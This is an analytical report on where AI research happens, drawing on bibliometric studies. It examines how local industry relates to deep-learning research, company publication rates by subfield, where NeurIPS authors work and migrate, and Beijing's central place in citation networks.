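Klinger and colleagues suggest that China's advantage may reflect access to data and supportive policies. Gaps in the company data may also explain part of it. Chinese provinces are much less visible in Crunchbase than in arXiv, so the industry terms probably miss many Chinese companies. If those companies helped local research, their influence would appear in the equation as an effect of China in general.

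### Does local industry cause the research?

Klinger and colleagues ran the same equation for other arXiv subjects, using the research and industries relevant to each. The combination of research and industry mattered more for computer vision and machine learning than for network architecture, data structures or logic. They suggest that the last three subjects are more mature, so inventors and users need less contact with each other.

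This comparison helps rule out the possibility that every kind of computer science does better near companies. It is weaker confirmation of the deep-learning result, because most deep-learning papers are in vision, machine learning and a few similar categories, so the equations for those subjects partly cover the same papers.

Using data on industry from before 2012 also rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, since papers from 2015 cannot have created companies that already existed. But an excellent university, a good supply of engineers, easy access to finance or a helpful regional government could have produced both companies in 2005 and deep-learning papers in 2015. The equation includes earlier specialisation and total research, but these capture only part of such advantages.

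Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude these explanations. They propose studying sudden changes in local industry that are unrelated to research, such as those caused by new regulations. If a rule drove companies out of one region and its AI research then declined compared with similar regions, that would be much better evidence that companies help local research. They also cannot tell whether companies help by sharing knowledge, attracting skilled people or paying for research.

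Deep-learning research was also more geographically concentrated than computer science as a whole throughout the period, which fits the idea that proximity matters. The leading regions' share of highly cited deep-learning papers fell suddenly around 2012, as researchers in new places entered the field, and then rose again. However, the same dip and recovery occurred across arXiv as a whole, so changes in who used arXiv may explain part of this pattern.

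### California

California ranked first among the world's regions in both datasets, with 15 percent of the activity in Crunchbase and 7 percent in arXiv. On these figures, its share of technology companies was about twice its share of research, but problems with both percentages make the gap hard to interpret. Companies may cluster more tightly than universities, which governments tend to spread across their territory.

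California's share of companies is probably too high, because Crunchbase covers American states better than Chinese provinces. The choice of regions also favours California, because the map treats the state, with about 39 million people, as one region but divides London into its boroughs. One of these, the City of Westminster, ranked third in the world for companies.

The research share may be too low because, from the 2019 version on, Klinger and colleagues left out papers by researchers at multinationals. They could not reliably match those companies to a single location. A paper that gives only "Google" as an affiliation, for example, could come from California, New York, London or Zurich. They kept this exclusion in the 2021 journal version, trained the sector program on about 200,000 company descriptions instead of 115,000, and reached the same conclusion.

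Leaving out multinationals' papers is a sensible precaution for most regions, but in California it may remove the laboratories that matter most to the question. In an invented example, 10,000 papers remain after the exclusion and 700 of them are from California, so the map shows its share as 7 percent. Multinationals wrote another 1,500 papers. California's true share is 11 percent (1,300 ÷ 11,500) if 600 of those came from the state, and 6.6 percent if only 60 did.

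It is unclear which papers the published figure covers. The 2018 version does not mention the exclusion, yet it gives California the same 7 percent as the 2021 version. The team may already have left the papers out in 2018, it may not have updated the figure, or the exclusion may have made little difference.

Assigning every company paper to the firm's headquarters would not solve the problem. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, counted papers written jointly by companies and universities at two general AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in China, had 612, compared with 407 for the rest of Microsoft. A headquarters rule would credit all 612 to the United States instead of China.

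Databases also list some famous papers under the wrong institution. In the lists of influential papers compiled by Li, Jin and colleagues, a 2017 vision paper by Kaiming He, then at Facebook's laboratory in California, appears under "Meta (Israel)". Another, from the University of California, Berkeley, appears under Berkeley College, a different institution in New York and New Jersey. Another error credits California with a paper from the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab in Darmstadt, Germany, which appears under Ubiquitous Energy, a Californian maker of solar windows. A few errors do not change a state's total much, but they could affect maps of highly cited work.

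More recent evidence on California mostly concerns companies. In *The Geography of Innovation*, an article for the consultancy Startup Genome, Wright (2025) found that Silicon Valley led other American regions in generative AI (programs that produce text, images and the like) and attributed this to the area's talent and resources. Successful deep-tech start-ups were spread over more places. Deep tech usually includes robotics, so this fits the strength of Pittsburgh and Boston in robotics research.

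The United States also ranks higher in counts of AI models than in counts of papers. Stanford HAI reports that the United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and China 30, although China leads in publications and citations. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter, gives 59 and 35, nearly the same ratio. Companies made more than 90 percent of the notable models. These figures are national, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California.

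The 2013 IEEE study found California very strong at combining AI with commercial products. Later evidence makes this plausible, since the state clearly has an exceptional number of AI companies, but it does not show how much applied research those companies do in California rather than in their offices elsewhere.

### Company papers in each subfield

The industry collaboration rate is the share of a subfield's papers with at least one author at a company. Despite the name, it includes papers written entirely inside companies. Li, Jin and colleagues calculated this rate for their five subfields and also counted the leading companies' papers.

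| Subfield | Industry collaboration rate | Leading company | Other prominent companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | about 25% | Alibaba (474) | IBM, Microsoft Research Asia, Huawei, Tencent |
| Computer vision | rose quickly in 2020–2024 | Google Research (950) | Adobe, SenseTime (371) |
| Machine learning | 11.4% in 2020–2024 | Google (348) | DeepMind |
| Language | fairly steady | Google Research (808) | Alibaba (391), DAMO Academy (249) |
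| Web and retrieval | 40–60%, with a peak of 54.9% in 2010–2014 | Alibaba (437) | Microsoft, Meituan |

Web and retrieval research has by far the closest ties to industry. Alibaba contributed to 6 percent of papers in that field, while Google Research contributed to 3.3 percent of vision papers. These percentages correct for totals that the study swapped. Google Research has more than twice as many papers in vision as Alibaba has in web and retrieval, but vision is a much larger field.

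Companies based in California, such as Google and Adobe, are most prominent in vision and language, while Chinese companies lead in web research and general AI. The study does not cover robotics, and the Research Almanac's low figure for robotics companies is not comparable with the study's results because the Almanac covers many more journals and conferences.

The rates are uncertain because of how the team identified companies. They searched authors' affiliations for 171 keywords, including "tech", "inc", "corp" and the names of well-known companies, but do not say whether the program matched only whole words. If it also matched parts of words, "tech" would match every institute of technology and "inc" would match Princeton. Even a whole-word search would count Georgia Tech and Virginia Tech as companies.

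Yamauchi and Katsurai took more care over this step. Because databases often omit affiliations, they extracted them from the PDFs of 20,549 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2010 to 2023. They matched most of the names to the ROR registry, which records whether an organisation is a company. For the rest, they combined three automatic methods, and people spent about 35 hours checking the cases where the methods disagreed.

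They found that 1,919 papers, or 9.3 percent, had both university and company authors. Li, Jin and colleagues found company authors on about 25 percent of papers at the same two conferences. Their figure also includes papers with only company authors, but those would have to make up nearly one paper in six to explain the whole difference. Some of the "companies" found by the keyword search were probably universities.

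Yamauchi and Katsurai's results also hint that proximity may matter. Zhejiang University had the most joint papers of any university, with 321, and it is in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. Tsinghua and Peking University came next, and both are in Beijing, the original home of Microsoft Research Asia. But all three universities publish a great deal of AI research, which could also explain their high counts. The University of Science and Technology of China came fourth, and it is in Hefei, some distance from both companies' main sites. A proper test would compare the number of joint papers with the number expected given the sizes of the university and the company.

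Working with a company also seems to make little difference to what researchers study. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that joint papers did not differ significantly in content from other papers, and that their first authors were mostly at universities. This counts against the idea that companies attract research mainly by supplying unusual problems. Companies could still have more influence on research topics in specialised fields such as recommendation than at the two general conferences studied.

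### The sudden fall in machine learning

The industry collaboration rate in machine learning is only 11.4 percent, which is surprising because companies have led much of the field since 2020. Li, Jin and colleagues call this a significant drop from earlier periods. They suggest that companies turned their attention to large language models and other systems, and built their own research teams, which reduced their need for academic partners. But the growth of in-house teams cannot explain the drop, because papers written entirely inside a company also count towards the rate.

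Missing affiliations are a more likely cause. The program could recognise a company only if OpenAlex had recorded the author's affiliation, and Hung found that OpenAlex had affiliations for only about half of all AI papers. The study's tables give no institution for the first author of several famous papers, including those on BERT and BART (language models from Google and Facebook) and PyTorch (a programming library developed largely at Facebook).

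If the true rate in machine learning were 25 percent, the same as in general AI, OpenAlex would have to lack affiliations for 54 percent of the papers for the rate to appear as 11.4 percent (1 − 11.4 ÷ 25). Given Hung's figure, that is quite possible.

If this explanation is right, the measured rate of international collaboration should have fallen too, because a paper without affiliations cannot be counted as international. In machine learning, the share of co-author pairs from different countries did fall, to 5.0 percent in 2020–2024, much lower than in the other subfields. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute this to worsening relations between the United States and China. But vision researchers worked in the same political climate, and the share of their papers with authors in more than one country kept growing, to 40 percent.

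Google's count for the main machine learning conferences also looks too low. Its 348 papers are 1.5 percent of that subfield's total, less than half Google Research's share of the vision papers (3.3 percent) or the language papers (3.5 percent, with the swapped totals corrected). Different names for Google's teams, such as Google Brain, may account for some of the gap.

The evidence that data are missing is incomplete. The tables show the institution that OpenAlex assigned to an author, while the keyword search used the original affiliation text. OpenAlex may have had this text for some papers but failed to match it to an institution. Counting the machine learning papers with no affiliation text in each period would settle this.

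Some of the decline may still be real. Yamauchi and Katsurai, who took affiliations from the papers themselves, found that the share of joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI rose until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Those conferences count as general AI in the five-subfield study, so this is only indirect evidence about machine learning. A modest real decline that missing data made look much larger would fit all of these findings.

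### Are company laboratories publishing less?

Companies as a group have probably published more papers, but their output has grown more slowly than that of academics, so their share has fallen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) estimates that the percentage of papers with industry funding has declined by 14 percent since 2020. If that is a relative decline, the number of such papers still rose as long as the total grew by more than 16 percent (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). The total almost certainly did, since the number of papers at the five conferences Coakley and colleagues studied increased tenfold between 2014 and 2024.

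The study reported by gentic.news found that researchers who join companies write fewer papers than they did at universities. Companies' total output can still grow because they have hired so many researchers.

Companies have also become more secretive about their most important work. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. Among the six companies scored every year by an AI transparency index, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

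Published research has meanwhile become more open. The share of empirical papers that provide both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, according to Coakley and colleagues. The contrast suggests that companies increasingly either publish a result fully or don't publish it at all. A map of papers shows only the published results.

Citations may correct part of this distortion. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* finds that AI researchers now engage more with industry-funded papers, even though these make up a smaller share of the total. A citation-based map should therefore give company laboratories more weight than a count of papers does. The correction is imperfect because industry-funded papers cite one another slightly more than other papers do, and because researchers cannot cite results that companies keep secret.

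Unpublished work lowers the research share of places with many company laboratories, and California probably loses more than most. It can also change a place's apparent speciality. Suppose a region has 1,000 AI papers, including 250 on vision and 300 on language, and vision makes up 25 percent of AI papers worldwide. The region's specialisation index in vision is 1. If its companies stop publishing 200 of the language papers, vision makes up 250 of the remaining 800, or 31 percent, and the index rises to 1.25. The region then appears to specialise in vision, although its research has not changed. This error is most likely where companies work on large language models, the systems they now disclose least about.

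## Universities, cities and the movement of researchers

The Chinese Academy of Sciences published nearly 20,000 AI papers from 2017 to 2022, more than any other institution, according to ETO. The next four institutions were also Chinese. The academy still ranked first in ETO's count of highly cited papers, but American institutions took more of the other top places.

### Rankings of institutions

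American universities and companies do even better when only the most cited papers are counted. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most cited AI papers of each year. In 2024, Stanford University and Google led with seven papers each, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Microsoft had five each. The gap is only two papers, so the exact order means little.

The Chinese portal 网易 lists 3,453 AI researchers at the academy for 2015 to 2024, 2,667 at Tsinghua University, 2,569 at Google, 2,461 at Microsoft and 2,385 at Stanford. By number of researchers, large companies are about level with the largest universities.

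Headcounts depend heavily on who qualifies as an AI researcher. The same figures show more than 63,000 in the United States and about 52,000 in China. Digital Science finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China but 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 American "authors and inventors". The two totals for China are close, while the highest US total is almost 16 times the lowest.

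Ranking institutions by their number of authors at NeurIPS, a selective conference, gives yet another order. In 2025, Tsinghua had the most, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to AI World data reported by KrASIA. The Chinese Academy of Sciences itself was not in the top four. Author counts at NeurIPS favor institutions with many machine-learning researchers, including doctoral students, rather than the large institutions that lead in total papers.

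The size of the Chinese Academy of Sciences depends partly on how it is defined. It is a federation of more than a hundred institutes in many Chinese cities, with its own universities. A researcher who works at an institute and teaches at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences may name both on a paper, and whole counting then gives each full credit.

*Application of artificial intelligence in Alzheimer's disease* ranks the University of London first among institutions with 80 papers, followed by the University of California system and Harvard with 74 each and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 70. Three of these four are federations or multi-campus systems. If the University of California's ten campuses had contributed equally, each would have had seven or eight papers. The study also lists University College London separately, although it belongs to the University of London.

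Counting an academy's institutes as one institution can also distort a map of subfields. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a well-known robotics institute in Shenyang and a pattern recognition group about 600 kilometres away in Beijing. Merged, they look like one institution that is strong in both subfields. The 2013 IEEE study treated shared institutions as a sign that fields interact, but merged institutes can produce that sign even if their researchers have no contact.

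### Where NeurIPS authors work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of its Carnegie China centre, provides the fullest recent evidence on where leading researchers work. It covers 5,823 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and their 25,677 authors.

The data came from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. AI tools processed the records and people checked the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). This gave Ma and Yang complete histories, from first degree to current employer, for 10,280 authors, or 40 percent of the total.

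Of those, 4,174 (40.6 percent) worked in China and 3,514 (34.2 percent) in the United States, according to the study's counts in a Korean newspaper report, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). In 2022, the shares were 27.1 percent for China and 46.4 percent for the United States, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

China's gain on the United States since 2022 is more certain than the size of its lead. China is ahead by 660 people among authors with complete histories, but another 15,397 authors lack them. If the United States led by 4.3 percentage points in that second group (660 ÷ 15,397), the two countries would be level. That is possible if, for example, company researchers are less likely than students to fill in their education. But for the American lead to be as large as it was in 2022, the United States would need to be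 ahead by about 36 points in that group, which is very unlikely.

The ranking of workplaces changed even more than the national totals.

| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking University |
| 2 | Tsinghua | Tsinghua |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST (South Korea) |
| 4 | Stanford | Shanghai Jiao Tong |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China |
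| 9 | University of California, Berkeley | Zhejiang |
| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

The number of Chinese universities in the top ten rose from two to five, and the number of companies fell from three to one. Google's fall to seventh place is doubtful, because AI World ranks it second at the same conference. The missing authors could explain the difference. The two counts may also cover different papers, since KrASIA reports that 5,290 were accepted.

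South Korea and Singapore also gained. KAIST, a science university in Daejeon, rose from 15th to third. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. Singapore employed 271 of the authors, a large number for a country of about six million people. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top institutions.

A country with more authors does not necessarily have more influence. A Chinese state institute that compares countries' AI capabilities found that China still had fewer highly cited papers at top AI conferences than the United States (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*).

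### Who stays and who leaves

The Carnegie Endowment study defines a researcher's origin as the place where they earned their first degree, regardless of nationality, and compares it with their current workplace.

| | First degrees, 2022 | First degrees, 2025 | Workplaces, 2025 | Share of graduates who stayed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.3% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 68.7% |
| United States | 19.8% | 13.3% | 34.2% | 88.7% |
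| Europe | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 60.1% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 77.2% |

The share of Chinese graduates working in China rose from 56.6 percent in 2022 to 68.7 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 31.8 to 21.2 percent. The change since the 2010s appears larger. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* describes an earlier study, with data up to 2018, in which about three quarters of Chinese authors worked abroad, most of them in the United States. The two studies may define Chinese researchers differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole change.

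Ma and Yang suggest two causes: China's AI industry offers more jobs, and American visa rules have become stricter, particularly for Chinese graduate students in science. Both are plausible, but the study does not separate their effects.

The United States still gains the most researchers. It had 2,300 with first degrees from elsewhere and had lost 155 of its own graduates, a net gain of 2,145. China had attracted 118 and lost 1,847, a net loss of 1,729. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, likewise describe American strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent".

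By these counts, about 97 percent of researchers working in China took their first degree there. In the United States, about 35 percent had an American first degree and about 36 percent had a Chinese one (about 1,250 people, or 21.2 percent of the 5,903 Chinese graduates). The US workforce therefore depends on migration much more than China's does.

These "flows" combine moves from different years, so a professor who moved from Beijing to Boston in 1998 counts the same as a student who arrived last year. A country can therefore still employ many foreign-trained researchers years after most new ones have stopped coming. Stanford HAI's figures are more current but leave out China. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Net migration was still positive in 2025, but its twelve-month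 average had fallen to 26, from a peak of about 325 in 2022.

Europe's position is also better than its retention rate suggests. It kept only 60 percent of its graduates, but its share of workplaces (6.9 percent) was slightly higher than its share of first degrees (6.4 percent), so arrivals more than made up for departures. The study lists the United Kingdom separately, so a German graduate who takes a job in London probably counts as leaving Europe, while an American who moves from Boston to San Francisco counts as staying in the United States.

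### NeurIPS is not all of AI

Ma and Yang say they use a single machine-learning conference because it allows like-for-like comparisons over time, captures elite researchers and extends an existing series. These are good reasons to use it for tracking machine learning, but it cannot represent computer vision, robotics or data mining, whose researchers publish much of their best work elsewhere.

China had 1.2 times as many researchers as the United States in the NeurIPS sample. In the same year, it had 2.8 times as many authors at CVPR, the main vision conference, and 3.7 times as many at the Web Conference. In 2024, the two countries were nearly level at the main robotics conferences. Applying the NeurIPS ratio to every subfield would therefore greatly underestimate China's lead in vision and web research and slightly overestimate it in robotics.

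The leading institutions also differ by subfield. Carnegie Mellon fell from fifth place at NeurIPS to outside the top ten, but it had the most authors of any institution at a major robotics conference in 2024.

Even for NeurIPS, the result depends on which authors the analyst includes. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis by The Economist in which half of the researchers presenting in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. 凤凰网 gives the 2025 figure as 51 percent, about six points below Carnegie's. The Economist's and Carnegie's analyses both show an increase.

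### Beijing and other cities

Institutions in the same city share a job market, so researchers can change employers without moving house. *Beijing's central role in global artificial intelligence research* (AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) maps 2.2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2019 by city. It uses Microsoft Academic Graph and assigns each paper to the city of its last author, who in many laboratories heads the group.

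Beijing has had the most AI scientists since 1995, the most papers since 2002 and the most citations since 2007. In 2019, it produced three times as many papers as Shanghai, which came second. Yet in 2017 it accounted for only about 5 percent of the world's AI papers. Judging by Hung's national figures for the surrounding years, that was roughly a quarter of China's output.

The 20 most cited cities together produced 18 to 20 percent of the world's papers, so AI research is spread over many places. Their share of citations was about 20 percent until 2013, then rose to more than 30 percent in 2017. Part of that rise comes from the method, because AlShebli and colleagues chose the 20 cities by their citations in 2017. This made the list more likely to include cities that happened to do well that year and to omit ones that had declined.

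Beijing's influence came mostly from the number of papers it produced. To adjust for this, the team compared the citations between cities with the number expected by chance. Beijing produced about 5 percent of the world's papers, so by chance it would receive about 5 percent of every other city's citations. Nearly all the other leading cities cited it less often than that. The only two cities that every other leading city cited more than expected were Mountain View in California, where Google has its headquarters, and Redmond near Seattle, where Microsoft has its own. Beijing had ten times as many papers as Mountain View but only twice as many citations, so an average paper from Mountain View received about five times as many citations.

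Affiliations that name an organisation but not its office may distort these city totals, as they can for California. Work from the academy's institute in Shenyang could be counted under Beijing, and papers from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could be counted under Redmond. Those Microsoft papers might help explain why Redmond was one of the Western cities that collaborated most with Beijing.

AlShebli and colleagues also describe Beijing as the main bridge between "Eastern" and "Western" cities. They measured this by finding the shortest routes through the network, where the distance between two cities is 1 divided by the number of citations between them, so more citations make cities closer. If an Eastern and a Western city have 10 citations between them, and each has 100 with Beijing, the direct route has a length of 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1, while the route through Beijing has a length of 1 ÷ 100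 + 1 ÷ 100 = 0.02. Beijing therefore counts as a bridge even though the two cities also cite each other directly.

On this measure, Beijing scored four times as high as all the other cities in the citation network combined. Its first place is unsurprising given its size. The score is good evidence that Beijing has strong links with both groups of cities, but weaker evidence that ideas would spread less easily without it.

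The data end in 2019 and do not distinguish subfields, so they cannot show whether Beijing leads in vision or data mining. The newer NeurIPS ranking suggests that the city has kept its position in machine learning, since Peking University and Tsinghua, the top two workplaces in 2025, are both there.

### How movement changes a place's speciality

Researchers who move usually keep working on the same subject, so hiring is one of the quickest ways for a university to enter a new subfield.

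Kaiming He is a well-known example of researcher movement in computer vision. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. According to 凤凰网, the ResNet paper is the most cited research paper of this century. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. A map based on affiliations places his early vision papers at Microsoft and his recent work in Massachusetts.

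Migration can spread a speciality or reinforce it, depending on who moves. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 400 work on vision in A and 200 in B. If 100 people chosen at random leave A for B, about 40 of them work on vision. Vision's share rises from 20 to 22 percent in B and stays at 40 percent in A, so the countries become more alike. But if the 100 who leave all work on other subjects, perhaps because A has few good jobs for them, vision's share rises to 44 percent in A and falls to 18 percent in B, so the countries become more different.

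The NeurIPS data do not record the subfields of the people who moved, so they cannot show which case is more common. If the Chinese graduates who went to the United States were representative of Chinese AI researchers, they would have brought some of China's emphasis on vision there. As more Chinese graduates stay in China, that influence should weaken.

Movement within a region may reinforce existing strengths. AlShebli and colleagues found that most AI scientists stayed in the same city between 2015 and 2019, and that the largest flows were between Eastern cities. Beijing attracted and supplied the most people. Researchers also cited papers from their own city far more than expected, even after the team allowed for distance, language and country. A new vision researcher in a city with many vision groups can therefore expect more colleagues, job offers and probably local citations than one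 in a city with few.

### International collaboration by subfield

Joint work lets researchers contribute to another country's speciality without moving there. In the five-subfield study, Li and colleagues found that 40.1 percent of vision papers from 2020 to 2024 had authors in more than one country, the highest rate of the five. Web and retrieval research followed at 38.0 percent. The rate in language research had grown from 11.2 percent in the early 2000s to 30.8 percent, while the rate in general AI peaked at 36.3 percent in 2015 to 2019. The rate in machine learning fell sharply after 2020, but missing affiliations may explain much of the drop.

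The vision figure may be slightly too high as a measure of cooperation between countries. The study lists Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so a paper by authors in Hong Kong and neighbouring Shenzhen probably counts as international. Hong Kong's universities are prominent in vision research.

Li and colleagues also calculated the share of co-author pairs that cross a border, which fell in most subfields after the 2010–2014 period. They suspect the main reason is declining exchange between China and the United States, but larger teams could also lower the share. In a paper with three authors, one of them abroad, two of the three pairs (67 percent) are international. With six authors and still only one abroad, five of the 15 pairs (33 percent) are international. Since teams grew in all five subfields, the fall in this share is weak evidence that countries are cooperating less.

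Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong were deeply involved in collaboration on vision, language and general AI, alongside China and the United States. In machine learning and web research, a few countries accounted for most of the collaboration. Smaller countries may therefore find it easier to enter vision through joint projects, which would help spread the subfield.

### Popular topics

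International collaboration is less common in a broader collection of papers. The *AI Frontier Index Report 2026 Q1*, by the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University, covers 118,000 AI papers from the start of 2025 to early 2026. About 60 percent involved more than one institution, and international collaboration accounted for 29.9 percent, according to *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网). The rate may differ from the one for vision because Li and colleagues included only papers from leading conferences.

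The index report also found that research in mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. It described reasoning over text and images, reinforcement learning and AI agents as active areas. The wider American range fits the research-space study, in which the United States specialised in a wide variety of topics. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since countries with more papers usually cover more topics and China has the most papers.

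How research is organised may contribute to this difference. 财新网 reports that universities and public institutes are still central to Chinese AI research and that a few leading companies and new laboratories have concentrated influence, whereas company researchers in the United States are involved in a wider range of work. Another possible reason is that fast-growing Chinese groups choose popular topics because shared benchmarks, such as those in computer vision, let them prove themselves quickly. If so, China's specialities may change faster than America's, because these groups will move on when the popular topics change.
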